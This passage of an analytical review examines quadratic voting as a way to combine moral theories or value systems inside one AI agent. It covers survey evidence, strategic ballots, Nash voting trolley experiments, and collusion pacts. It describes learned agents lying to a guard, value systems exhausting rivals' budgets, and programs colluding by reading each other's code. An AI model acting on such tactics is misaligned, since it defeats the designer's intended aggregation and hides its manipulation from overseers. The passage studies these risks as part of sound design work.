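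Intensity can also be a poor guide when voters want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, describes a result by Benhaim and colleagues that when voters share a goal but have unequal information about a proposal's quality, the rising price of votes can lead the better-informed voters to abstain, making quadratic voting do worse than linear voting. Value systems that disagree only about facts would do better to pool their evidence than to spend credits against each other.

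### What people do with credits

In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) surveyed registered US voters about ten policies, including gun background checks, abortion and the minimum wage. They randomly assigned people to answer using a seven-point Likert scale, from strong opposition to strong support, a quadratic budget of 100 credits, or both in turn. The table compares the groups that used only one method.

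| | Likert scale | Quadratic credits |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,095 | 1,048 |
| Average time spent voting | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of revisions | 1 | 5 |
| Proposals that respondents revised | 8% | 35% |
| Average rating of the survey, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Among the 1,055 people who used both methods, 13.1% took the most extreme position on at least eight policies when they used the Likert scale. When they used credits, only 7.2% cast three or more votes on at least eight policies. The budget made people choose between their concerns, and they seem to have thought harder about those concerns, although they enjoyed the survey slightly less.

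Quarfoot and colleagues also asked people which issues they wanted more information about so that they could take action. Among supporters of a policy who cast at least three votes, those who cast more votes were more likely to ask for information, a difference that the top of the Likert scale couldn't show. But people only had to tick a box to ask, and their credits didn't affect any actual decision.

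Unusually few people cast zero votes on a policy. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some spent their few leftover credits on issues they were neutral about. A program voting on behalf of a moral theory could avoid this by casting fractional votes. It would also not need to revise its ballot if someone had already recorded how strongly the theory favors or opposes each policy, though that person might well have needed several attempts.

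#### Checking votes against behaviour

Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022) summarises online experiments in which University of Illinois researchers compared quadratic voting with Likert scales. Participants completed one type of survey, then entered a lottery for $35 and said how much of the prize they would donate to each option. The options were charities in one experiment and aspects of watching video in another. Quadratic ballots matched the donations significantly better than Likert answers did, and medium and large credit budgets worked better than small ones.

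In a third experiment, neither a linear price with a budget nor a quadratic price without one did significantly better than the Likert scale. The Crowd Dynamics Lab concludes that both the budget and the quadratic price are necessary. That conclusion is too strong for preliminary results, because a method can fail to do significantly better than the Likert scale without doing significantly worse than quadratic voting. Everyone also had the same $35 to give away, so the donations mainly test whether a ballot reflects one person's priorities.

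Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, come closer to testing comparisons between people. They asked a representative sample of US citizens about ten issues, randomly assigning each person to Likert questions, Likert questions with a follow-up about personal importance, or a quadratic budget of 100 credits. Respondents could then act on their opinions, for example by donating to a gun-control group or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. Both the follow-up question and the credits were better than Likert questions alone at identifying who would act, and the credits gave the most consistent improvement.

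This is the best evidence here that equal budgets can give some indication of how much different people care. Cavaillé and colleagues still ask whether two people who each spend 9 credits on a proposal care about it equally, and point out that "extremely important" may mean different things to different people. Perhaps the method works because most people have roughly similar amounts at stake across ten national issues, but there is no reason to expect that utilitarianism and a rule against pork have similar amounts at stake.

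Moral theories don't donate money or write letters, so there is no independent behaviour to check their votes against. Parties to a merged AI do have a record of such behaviour. If one of them has made large sacrifices for a cause elsewhere, that is some evidence of how much it cares, and the designer could consider it when setting budgets.

Longer ballots are harder for people to complete. In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people quadratic surveys with either 6 or 24 options. Some voted from a plain list, while others first sorted the options into positive, neutral and negative groups. Those who sorted first spent more time on each option and moved around the list less between edits. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that people often form their preferences only when they see the options. A program can handle thousands of issues, but a person who has to say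 how much each one matters under a moral theory may be making up the answers as they go.

#### California propositions and Colorado bills

In their California study, Casella and Sanchez gave 313 people a simplified quadratic vote on four initiatives, which concerned bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public bonds. Each person could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5, or one of weight 2. 40% chose the single vote of weight 2, although only 24% should have, given the priorities they had stated.

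All four results were the same as under majority rule, but the immigration proposal lost the quadratic vote by only 124.6 to 124.4. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 of them by sampling from the responses. Averaged over several assumptions about how people vote, a minority won at least one issue in 30% of the quadratic elections. Quadratic voting achieved 98% of the possible gain over random decisions and majority rule achieved 94%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the simulation used the votes people had actually cast, 36% of the elections with a minority victory produced lower welfare than majority rule would have.

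These figures can't show whether equal budgets measure how much people care in absolute terms. Casella and Sanchez estimated welfare by asking each person to divide 100 points among the four initiatives according to importance, so someone with strong feelings about all four counted as much as someone who barely cared about any. The experiment assumed that everyone should have equal say and tested only how well the votes carried out that rule.

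Democrats in the Colorado legislature also used quadratic voting in 2019 to find out which bills mattered most to their members, who each had a reason to call their own bill the most important. According to Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019), each member received 100 tokens, and casting n votes for a bill used n² tokens. Cheng and colleagues put the number of bills at 107, so a member couldn't have cast one whole vote for each. The exercise shows that a political group will use the method to set priorities, but without a comparison group it is weak evidence of whether the priorities were better.

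Equal budgets also suit members of one caucus unusually well, because they have the same formal status, face the same list of bills and will need one another's support again next year. Value systems may have none of this in common, so only an agreement or a principle of fairness can justify giving them equal budgets.

#### Language models as voters

Language models might eventually fill in ballots for value systems. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) sets out a benchmark that gives a model some preferences, a voting rule and information about an election, then compares its ballot with the best one available. No 2025 or 2026 study appears to do this with quadratic budgets.

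As a first test, researchers could describe a moral theory with intensities of 4 and 3 on two issues, give a model 100 credits, and see whether it casts 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second. They could then multiply both intensities by ten to check that the ballot stays the same, and add an unrelated third issue to check that the first two votes keep their ratio. If the model failed, its ballots would be unreliable even as a record of the theory's own priorities.

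## Whether a few voters who can predict one another spend truthfully

A system's best ballot is truthful only if one more vote is equally likely to change the result on every issue. That is roughly true in a large electorate, where voters are each a tiny part of the total and all face almost the same opposition. But a merged agent may have only three to ten value systems. In a group of three, each system holds a third of the credits and faces a different pair of opponents. The systems may also know one another's values in detail, since one designer may have written them all down.

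The system in the earlier example has 100 credits and intensities of 4 and 3. If a vote is equally likely to be decisive on either issue, the system casts 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second. If a vote on the second issue is four times as likely to be decisive, the products of intensity and the chance of being decisive are in the ratio 4 to 12, and the system casts 3.2 votes on the first issue and 9.5 on the second.

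### Voting against known ballots

Suppose system A knows exactly how the others will vote on four proposals. A has 100 credits, can cast only whole votes and wants all four proposals to pass. A proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against.

| Issue | A's intensity | Others' total | A's truthful votes | Result | A's best votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −12 | 8 | Fails | 0 | Fails |
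| 2 | 4 | +5 | 4 | Passes | 0 | Passes |
| 3 | 4 | −6 | 4 | Fails | 7 | Passes |
| 4 | 2 | −6 | 2 | Fails | 7 | Passes |

Truthful votes gain A only 4, from a proposal that would have passed anyway. The best ballot gains 10. It spends credits only on issues 3 and 4, the two close contests, and skips issue 1, where winning would take 13 votes (169 credits), and issue 2, which is safe. Anyone who read this ballot as truthful would conclude that A doesn't care about issue 1, its highest priority, and cares equally about issues 3 and 4.

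A program can find such a ballot quickly. Winning an issue that A is losing uses credits equal to the square of the number of votes needed, and A's gain is its intensity on that issue. Choosing the set of issues with the largest total gain within the budget is a standard computing exercise called the knapsack problem. Solving it for 20 issues and 100 credits takes about 2,000 simple steps.

### When two systems respond to each other

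The other systems can adjust their votes too. Suppose the two systems from the earlier example of a changing issue list, A and B, have 100 credits each. A's intensities on the two proposals are 4 and 3, and B's are −3 and 4. If both vote truthfully, the first proposal passes by 8 to 6 and the second passes unopposed, so A gains 7 and B gains 1.

Both systems want proposal 2, and a single vote is enough to pass it. Each would therefore like the other to cast that vote, so that it can spend all its own credits on proposal 1, where the two disagree. The table shows what each system gains.

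| | B puts everything on issue 1 | B puts everything on issue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A puts everything on issue 1 | A 0, B 0 | A 7, B 1 |
| A puts everything on issue 2 | A 3, B 4 | A 3, B 4 |

This game has two stable outcomes. If A commits its 10 votes to issue 1, B could block proposal 1 only by using all its credits there, and then nobody would vote for proposal 2, so B does better to give way. If B commits first, A can at most tie on issue 1, so A gives way and proposal 1 fails. If both refuse to give way, both proposals fail, which is worse for both systems than truthful voting. The result depends on which system expects the other to give way, which their intensities don't determine.

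Two systems that disagree about everything may have no stable pair of ballots. Suppose A wants two proposals to pass, B wants both to fail, and each has 100 credits, enough for 10 votes on one proposal. B can block both proposals by matching A's votes on each. But B can't afford 10 votes on both, so A can always pass one by putting all its credits where B has cast fewer than 10. Whatever ballots they cast, one of them could therefore do better by changing its own. If votes must be whole numbers, an equilibrium does exist, but only if the systems choose their ballots at random. The same argument works if the price of votes is linear.

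People may not need to find the equilibrium to benefit from a vote budget. In laboratory experiments, Casella and colleagues (2006) tested storable votes, the scheme in which each extra vote uses the same amount of the budget, which Casella later compared with quadratic voting in California. Participants' choices followed the theory only loosely, but the efficiency gains matched its predictions almost perfectly in every version of the experiment. This is encouraging for small groups of people, but it is weaker evidence about programs that can calculate the best reply to any ballot.

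### What uncertainty restores

Truthful voting can be the best choice even in a very small group if each system knows little about the others. Suppose A thinks the others' total on each issue is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. Each vote A casts then raises a proposal's chance of passing by five percentage points, regardless of the issue or how many votes A has already cast on it. Because this increase is always the same, A's best ballot is truthful.

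Ecoffet and Lehman use the term "tactical voting" for misrepresenting one's preferences based on knowledge of the other voters. One way to prevent this is to hide each system's values from the others. Parties to a shared AI could submit sealed ballots, although they may know each other well enough to guess one another's votes. Hiding the values of moral theories is harder, because anyone who understands utilitarianism can predict how it would vote on a trolley problem.

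Voters usually have some idea of how a vote will go. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) studied large populations that buy votes with money and are unsure how opinion is divided. Each person's own opinion is weak evidence of what others think, so the underdog's supporters tend to think the contest is closer than the favourite's supporters do. They therefore buy more votes, which gives the underdog an unfair advantage. This advantage can't grow very large, because it would reverse if the underdog became the favourite.

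In Weyl's examples, this effect never raised the inefficiency of quadratic voting above 5%, where 100% would mean always choosing the worse option. In an example based on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage, inefficiency was 4%, compared with 47% for majority rule. Majority rule did better in some cases where opinion was spread symmetrically around an unknown average. Weyl used approximations instead of full proofs and said he was about 75% confident in the underlying conjecture.

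These figures are a poor guide to a group of four value systems. In a vote among millions, one person's opinion is weak evidence about the others, but here each system holds a quarter of the values that determine the result. Weyl's model also treats voters as random draws from one population, which the four systems are unlikely to be.

#### Mistakes and voting for its own sake

Voters can also misjudge their chance of deciding the result. In one of Weyl's models, each voter's estimate is off by a random factor that has a mean of 1, a standard deviation of *s* and no connection with the voter's values. If the two sides are evenly balanced, the inefficiency of quadratic voting in a large population approaches

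1/2 − 1/(2√(1 + *s*²)).

By this formula, quadratic voting has an inefficiency of about 5% when *s* is 0.5 and about 10% when *s* is about 0.76. Majority rule also has an inefficiency of about 10% if values follow a normal distribution. If one side clearly has more at stake, overestimating the chance can help, because ordinary voters then buy more votes, which makes it harder for one extreme voter to buy the result.

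A credit budget removes some of these errors. If a value system overestimates its chance of being pivotal by the same factor on every issue, the factor cancels out and its ballot stays the same. Errors that differ between issues still distort the ballot, and a small group has too few voters for those errors to average out.

Weyl also considers people who get some satisfaction from expressing a preference, whether or not it affects the result. That satisfaction would make a credit ballot more truthful. Suppose a system has intensities of 4 and 3 on two issues, no chance of changing the first result and a 20% chance per vote of changing the second. If it cares only about results, it casts all 10 votes on the second issue. If each vote also brings it a benefit equal to its intensity on that issue, a vote is worth 4 on the first issue and 3.6 on the second, so it casts 7.4 votes on the first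 and 6.7 on the second. A designer could train voting programs to value accurate ballots, but the stronger that motive is, the closer the designer comes to computing the votes directly.

### Abandoning a favourite, and abstaining

Strategic voting takes another form when only one option can win. Georgescu and colleagues give an example in which a voter has 16 credits and knows how many votes each option already has.

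| Option | Worth to the voter | Votes from others | Voter's best ballot | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 900 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 910 | −100 | 0 | −100 |

The voter slightly prefers option 3 but has no hope of getting it elected. Putting all 16 credits on option 2 makes it win by one vote and gains the voter 900. Georgescu and colleagues call this favourite betrayal. It does no obvious harm here, since option 2 is nearly as good for the voter. But a popular option can lose if many voters abandon it because they expect others to do the same.

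In another of their examples, where voters pay with money, a voter does best to abstain. A values option X at 40 and option Y at 30, and B has cast 5 votes for Y and 5 against X. The cheapest way for A to force a tie is to cast 5 votes for X and 5 against Y, which costs 50. A tie would give X an even chance and raise A's expected value by only 5, so A abstains. In a single election with credits instead of money, A would lose nothing by voting, because leftover credits are worthless. But if the credits also have to cover later decisions, A again has a reason to concede this one.

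Georgescu and colleagues prove that a computer can check whether a set of ballots is an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. For one voter with a fixed budget of *B* credits and *m* options, the number of steps grows in proportion to *m*²*B*√*B*. With 10 options and 100 credits, this comes to 100,000. For each vote total with which an option might win, the method calculates how many credits the voter would need to raise some options to that total and keep the others below it. It then finds the best combination within the budget.

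A designer could use this test on truthful ballots to find out which systems would gain by changing their votes. But it can't find a stable set of ballots or guarantee that one exists. A voter who knows the other ballots could run the same calculation to work out how to manipulate the result.

### The Nash voting experiments

In 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman published experiments in which learning programs could discover such strategies. In their grid worlds, a trolley is heading towards 1 to 10 people on the track, with the number drawn at random for each episode. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and can intervene by reaching a switch or pushing a large man onto the track. The networks for the two theories, utilitarianism and a duty-based one, received as input the number of people on the track, the credences and their own remaining budgets.

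Ecoffet and Lehman give an example of a single round of voting under a linear rule, where each vote uses one unit of budget. A theory with 20% credence casts 1 vote for doing nothing and 2 against switching, using 3 units. A theory with 80% credence casts half a vote against doing nothing and 1 for switching, using 1.5 units. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and adds the results, giving −0.2 for doing nothing and +0.4 for switching, so the agent switches.

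Each experiment trained the agent for 10 million time steps. Every 500,000 steps, the researchers plotted what the agent would do for each combination of credence and *X*. The experiments used four versions of the trolley problem, with these values for the two theories.

| Version | Option | Utilitarianism | Duty-based theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch, harming 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |
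| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| | Switch, harming 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |
| Guard | Lie to a guard | 0 | −0.5 |
| | Push the man, possible only after lying | −1 | −4 |
| | Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |
| Doomsday | The two classic options, or a catastrophe | −300 for the catastrophe | −10 for the catastrophe |

#### Stakes and compromise

In the classic version, neither network had any later use for its budget, so each spent all of it on its preferred action. The utilitarian network therefore cast as many votes to save nine people as to save one, and the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track.

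Ecoffet and Lehman then gave the agent two trolley problems in a row, with one budget for both and a new, unknown *X* in the second. The first decision now depended somewhat on the stakes. When few people were in danger, a network saved some of its budget in case the second problem was worse. This supports the argument for a budget that covers a series of decisions, although unstable training made the boundary between switching and doing nothing uneven. Variance voting responded to the stakes even with only one decision.

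The double version includes an obvious compromise, switching, which harms two people. It is nearly as good as pushing under utilitarianism and much less bad under the duty-based theory. Nash voting chose it only at a few scattered points where the credences were almost equal. If the duty-based theory has 55% credence, its network can spend its whole budget on votes for doing nothing. With equal budgets of 1, doing nothing then gets 0.55 against at most 0.45 for any alternative, so the network can secure its favourite option without compromising.

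Variance voting often chose the compromise, switching. For a single vote with equal credences and 10 people on the track, its formula gives switching +0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27. In the experiments, it chose switching when the credences were fairly close, and more often as *X* rose.

Ecoffet and Lehman changed the training to test whether the networks failed to compromise because their opponents were too predictable. Each network now represented a randomly chosen theory, which could be utilitarianism, the duty-based theory or an invented theory especially opposed to switching. Neither network had information about which opponent it faced. When utilitarianism later met the duty-based theory, the agent sometimes switched. This is direct evidence that predictable opponents make compromise harder, although this experiment was unstable too.

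#### The doomsday comparison

Nash voting did better in the doomsday version because adding the catastrophe as an option didn't change the agent's decisions. With variance voting, adding it often changed the agent's choice from switching to doing nothing, as the spoiled curry changed Kira's order.

The effect can be large in a single vote with five people on the track. When the only options are switching and doing nothing, variance voting puts them 2 units apart under each theory. Adding the catastrophe as an option shrinks that gap to 0.03 under utilitarianism and 0.22 under the duty-based theory. The agent would then need about 89% credence in utilitarianism to switch.

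#### How much the experiments can show

The quadratic and linear prices gave the same results in the classic, two-decision and doomsday experiments, but different results in the guard version and in the double version, with known or unknown opponents. At the quadratic price, the agent sometimes chose the compromise in the double version, an apparent improvement that Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to unstable training. They do so because, in the guard version at the same price, the agent also lied to the guard without going on to push the man, which gains nothing under either theory and is wrong under one. The agent rarely did this at the linear price.

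The instability may come from the lack of a stable equilibrium rather than from poor training settings. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the networks two double trolley problems in a row. The results never settled at either price, and the researchers weren't sure that a stable equilibrium existed. The example of two systems that disagree about everything shows how a network could keep adjusting to its opponent's latest ballot without ever settling.

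Where results were unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium rather than the last one. They report no repeat runs with different random starting points, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern was due to chance. The experiments also involved only two theories and at most two dilemmas in a row. The lack of compromise in a single decision has a clear explanation and would probably appear again, but the experiments are much weaker evidence of how five theories would share a budget over thousands of decisions.

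### Exhausting a rival's budget

Ecoffet and Lehman also worry, though they didn't test this, that a theory might steer the agent into situations where its rivals have a lot at stake, so that the rivals use up their budgets and have little influence later. A theory could also vote for actions that set two rivals against each other. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that methods for encouraging cooperation between learning agents might help.

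A small example shows how such a tactic could work. A and B have 100 credits each and disagree about proposal 1, with intensities of 5 and −5. Each casts 10 votes, so they tie and the proposal fails. A then adds a decoy proposal that would barely benefit A but would harm B by 12. The table shows the truthful votes.

| | A's votes for | B's votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 alone | 10.0 | 10.0 | Fails |
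| Proposal 1 with the decoy on the list | 10.0 | 3.8 | Passes |
| Decoy | 0.2 | 9.2 | Fails |

B spends 85 credits to stop something that A barely wants, and A wins proposal 1. B can't safely ignore the decoy, because if B put everything on proposal 1, A couldn't win there and could use its credits to pass the decoy instead. The tactic works better the more A knows about what B fears.

One possible defence is to make each system's spending depend on how much its influence harms the others. In *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021), each participant reports its preferences and gets a fixed number of tokens. A program repeatedly adjusts the outcome to improve a weighted sum of those preferences. In each round, participants choose their own weights and spend tokens to cover the loss their influence causes the others. In the example, blocking the decoy would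 cause A almost no loss, so B would spend almost no tokens.

Braverman proves that truthful reporting is close to the best strategy if the process settles down. If a participant could have done at most ε better with hindsight, it could gain at most 2ε by lying about its preferences, within the choices the process offers it. The result doesn't require many participants. However, Braverman doesn't expect a proof that the process always settles, and leaves the application to voting for later work. A designer can check after a run whether the condition holds.

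### Who controls the agenda

The decoy works because A can add issues to the list. Even without that power, a system might gain by choosing the order of the votes, because early votes use up credits from the shared budget before anyone knows how later ones will go. The order of unrelated issues wouldn't matter if each issue had its own votes.

Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, studied a committee that votes on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Each member has one ordinary vote per proposal and a single bonus vote to use on any of them. When a chair chooses the order of the proposals, that order can reveal which ones the chair cares about most, and the other members can take that into account. The game has several equilibria, which differ in how much the order reveals, but the effect on welfare is minor.

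In a laboratory experiment without vote budgets, Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, found that chairs ordered proposals to their own advantage. Other members punished them only weakly, partly because chairs were more likely than ordinary members to return support they had received.

Casella's result is reassuring about the order of decisions on a fixed list, but an agent has no such list when its actions affect which decisions it faces next. A value system that wins one vote can therefore influence which decisions come up later. A designer who can't fix the list in advance could give each kind of decision its own budget, so that a crisis in one area can't use up the credits for the others. But separate budgets would also prevent a value system from moving credits to the area that matters most to it, and allowing such moves is much of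 the reason for having a vote budget.

### Work since 2024

No published study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the Nash voting experiments with more theories or tested whether learning agents try to exhaust one another's budgets. Among the closest recent work on related problems, *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) uses several learning agents to suggest how human voters could adjust their ballots to reach a fair compromise on which public projects to fund. In its model, voters' preferences depend on a project's cost and its contribution to wider issues.

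*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) extends a quadratic payment scheme to strategic voters who forecast a project's effects as well as state what they want. Its efficiency guarantee, taken from earlier work by Eguia and colleagues, still holds only as the number of voters grows large, so it offers little assurance for a group of three or four.

Recent designs for machine ethics mostly avoid strategic voting because the moral theories in them don't vote. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) scores plans by how unacceptable they are under several moral theories. In one test case, the planner decides whether Hal may steal from Carla if he compensates her, and it chooses a middle course that is best for Carla within Hal's budget. Planning generally took longer as the number of moral considerations grew. *Accounting for Context* (2026) adjusts the credence in each theory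 to the situation, then takes a weighted average of the theories' evaluations. Neither system gives theories a vote budget, so neither creates an incentive to save votes or to make other theories waste theirs.

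## Collusion between value systems

So far, each value system has chosen its votes alone. Two systems that plan their ballots together can get more from the same credits, because each additional vote a system casts on an issue takes more credits than its last. A ninth vote on an issue takes 17 credits from a system that has already cast eight, but only 1 credit from a system that has cast none. A given number of votes therefore takes the fewest credits when it is spread evenly over as many systems as possible. Ten votes take 100 credits from one system, 25 each from two systems, or 1 each from ten.

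Suppose value system A cares only about issue 1, B cares only about issue 2, and each has 100 credits. If they act separately, each casts 10 votes on its own issue. If both split their credits evenly between the issues, each casts about 7.07 votes per issue, and each issue gets about 14.1. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, prove that this even split is the best the pair can do and that it multiplies the influence of each by √2. Larger pacts gain more. In an example from *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025), three voters with three credits each want different proposals. Acting alone, each gives their own proposal √3, or about 1.7, votes. If they all cast one vote for each proposal instead, every proposal gets 3.

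Systems with similar priorities gain little from colluding. If their truthful ballots are (8, 6) and (6, 8), both switching to (7, 7) saves each only 2 credits.

### Two ways to cut the bill

Georgescu and colleagues study pacts that leave every vote total unchanged. They call a pact strictly beneficial if no member spends more than before and at least one spends less, and they give two methods for finding such pacts.

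One method of collusion is to remove votes that cancel out. Suppose five voters cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on the same option. The ten votes against offset ten of the thirteen in favour, so the voters can drop ten votes from each side and keep the same net result of three in favour.

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes before | 7 | −9 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Credits before | 49 | 81 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 157 |
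| Votes after | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Credits after | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The other method exchanges votes one for one, and works even when the members agree about which options to support.

| | A's votes | A's credits | B's votes | B's credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6, 5, −4 | 77 | 10, 1, −1 | 102 |
| After | 7, 4, −3 | 74 | 9, 2, −2 | 89 |

A takes over one of B's ten votes for the first option, which uses 13 more of A's credits and saves B 19. In return, B takes over one of A's votes for the second option and one against the third, which saves A 16 credits and uses 6 more of B's. The vote totals for the three options stay at 16, 6 and −5.

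Value systems can also exchange votes in a circle. If A has more votes on issue 1 than on issue 2, B more on 2 than on 3, and C more on 3 than on 1, each can move a vote to the issue where it has fewer. The vote total on each issue stays the same, and nobody spends more credits. Georgescu and colleagues expect almost every real election to contain a circle in which someone saves credits.

If voters pay with money, this kind of pact benefits its members directly by lowering their bill. Under a fixed budget, unspent credits are worthless, so the pact helps its members only when they spend the saved credits on something else.

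### Two systems against a third

The earlier example with three favourite projects shows the effect the savings can have. A's truthful ballot there was (9, −3, −3, −1), which used all 100 of its credits. B and C had matching ballots, and every system gained 3.

Now A and B both cast the average of their two truthful ballots, (3, 3, −3, −1). The totals stay the same, but each ballot takes only 28 credits. Each partner then uses 16 of the 72 credits it saved to cast two more votes against C's project.

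| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | −5 | −1 | 44 |
| B | 3 | 3 | −5 | −1 | 44 |
| C | −3 | −3 | 9 | −1 | 100 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 | |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | |

A and B now gain 9 − 3 = 6 each, while C loses 6. If the three scales are comparable, the total gain falls from 9 to 6.

C could respond by casting 6 votes against each of the partners' projects, which takes 72 credits. All four proposals would then fail, and every system would finish at zero. But A and B each have 56 credits left. If each spends 98 credits to vote (6, 6, −5, −1), together they have 12 votes for each of their own projects and 10 against C's. C can't cast more than 10 votes on any issue, so it can neither block their projects nor pass its own.

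A could also gain 6 without a partner by casting 7 votes for its own project and 6 against B's, as long as the others vote truthfully. But B could then rescue its project by putting all its credits there. The pact gives A and B the same gain, and the excluded system can't undo it.

### Whether the partners keep their promise

Each partner could gain more by breaking the agreement. Suppose B votes (3, 3, −5, −1) as agreed and C votes truthfully. If A votes (1, 0, −4, −1), A's project passes and the other two fail, so A gains 9. The table shows the gains of A and B, in that order.

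| | B keeps the pact | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the pact | 6, 6 | −3, 9 |
| A breaks it | 9, −3 | −3, −3 |

Whatever one partner does, the other does no worse by breaking the pact, but both are worse off if both break it than if both keep it. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma.

*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) finds the same problem in quadratic funding, a related scheme that subsidises projects. The scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and pays out the square of the sum. Suppose two people each have a project and $100 to contribute. If each gives $50 to both projects, each project receives (2√50)² = $200, so each person is $100 better off. If one keeps the deal but the other gives nothing in return, the first person's project receives only $50, and that person loses $50. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*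 (2018), which introduced the scheme, also notes that individual incentives strongly discourage some kinds of collusion, but it considers collusion perhaps the scheme's greatest challenge.

This protection is weaker when the same voters meet repeatedly. Yu and colleagues warn that the value of future cooperation may then outweigh the gain from a single betrayal, and they recommend changing the voters often. An agent's moral theories may vote together on thousands of decisions, and replacing them would change the agent's values. Programs may also be able to read each other's code. A's program could then keep the pact if and only if B's code shows that B will keep it too, which removes the incentive to cheat even in a single vote.

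### How large a coalition has to be

Weyl also examined collusion in a large electorate that buys votes with money. In this model, a group of *M* people learn one another's values and choose their votes to maximise their total gain.

A colluding group of *M* members buys *M* times as many votes as its members would buy separately. A lone voter with value *u* and pivotal chance *p* buys *pu*/2 votes, so members whose values add up to *U* buy *pU*/2 in total if they act separately. In a group, each member counts the benefit of a vote to all the others and so buys *pU*/2 votes, which brings the group's total to *MpU*/2. Two people with values of 3 each would buy 3*p* votes in total if they acted separately and 6*p* as a group.

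Weyl focuses on the worst case, in which the colluders are the most extreme people on one side. He estimates how many it would take to do serious damage in an electorate like California's, using a distribution that includes a few people with very strong preferences.

| What happens | Colluders needed |
|---|---|
| Nobody expects the group, and its members keep their promises | 3 to 7 |
| Nobody expects the group, but its members can break their promises | Nearly 100 |
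| Everyone knows such a group may be at work | About 1,000 |

Colluders' temptation to break their promises limits collusion mainly when the two sides are evenly balanced. When one side is well ahead, members of a conspiracy to overturn the result are more likely to keep their promises, because once one has bought half the necessary votes, another can buy the rest much more cheaply. If there is also a firm limit on how strongly any voter can care about the outcome, two colluders whom the other voters don't expect may be enough to overturn the result.

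The last row depends on how outsiders react. If they suspect a conspiracy, they expect a closer result and buy more votes, which the conspirators then have to outbid. Weyl estimates that if everyone expected the 100 strongest opponents of gay marriage to collude, inefficiency would rise only from 0.058% to about 0.5%. These results are again approximations, and Weyl was at least 90% confident in them.

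Georgescu and colleagues, citing a later version of Weyl's analysis, say that a harmful coalition in California would need about the square root of the electorate, or several thousand people. This estimate matches Weyl's result for a coalition that outsiders expect, when there is a limit on how strongly people care. It is much more reassuring than his figure of 3 to 7 people for a coalition that nobody expects.

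None of this is reassuring for a group of three value systems, where any pair holds two thirds of the credits. Outsiders in Weyl's model protect themselves by spending more money, but C has a fixed budget and can only move credits from one issue to another. Even that doesn't help against the stronger version of the pact. Weyl also expects the authorities to notice a conspiracy of a hundred people or more, but a pact between two programs may leave no evidence except their votes.

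### Whether other voting rules do better

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* that quadratic voting gives too much power to groups that can organise. A bloc is more likely than one person to decide an election, so its members have more reason to vote and inform themselves. Hanson argued that under ordinary voting, this advantage stops growing once the bloc's members are sure to vote and know which side they prefer. Under quadratic voting, a larger bloc also has more reason to buy votes, so its advantage keeps growing. He later corrected part of the argument, because bloc members can also trade votes with one another, and the gains from trading keep growing with the bloc's size under both systems.

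A reader replied that ordinary voting rewards collusion more than quadratic voting does. If *v* votes cost *v*ᵃ credits, a higher *a* makes it more useful to spread votes over several people, and one vote per person is the extreme case. If *m* voters each care about a different issue and agree to spread their credits evenly over all *m* issues, each issue gets *m*^(1 − 1/*a*) times as many votes as it would without the pact.

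| Price of *v* votes | Pact of 2 | Pact of 3 | Pact of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* (linear) | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| *v*² (quadratic) | × 1.4 | × 1.7 | × 3.2 |
| *v*³ | × 1.6 | × 2.1 | × 4.6 |
| One vote per issue | × 2 | × 3 | × 10 |

The last row assumes that members would otherwise have abstained on one another's issues.

The price of votes also determines how many issues a system outside the pact can contest. Suppose a pact of *m* systems spreads its votes evenly over many issues, and one outsider with the same budget as each member knows this. The outsider can match the pact's votes on one issue in *m* at a linear price, but only one in *m*² at the quadratic price. Against a pact of two, that is half of the issues or a quarter. Under ordinary voting, with one vote per issue, the outsider loses every issue, so the reader's reply seems right about that case. But a designer who worries mainly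 about pacts has a reason to prefer a linear price.

Majority rule is vulnerable to the same pact in the three-system example. A and B could agree to vote for each other's projects and against C's. Their projects would then pass by two votes to one, and the gains would again be 6, 6 and −6.

### Simulated attacks on funding votes

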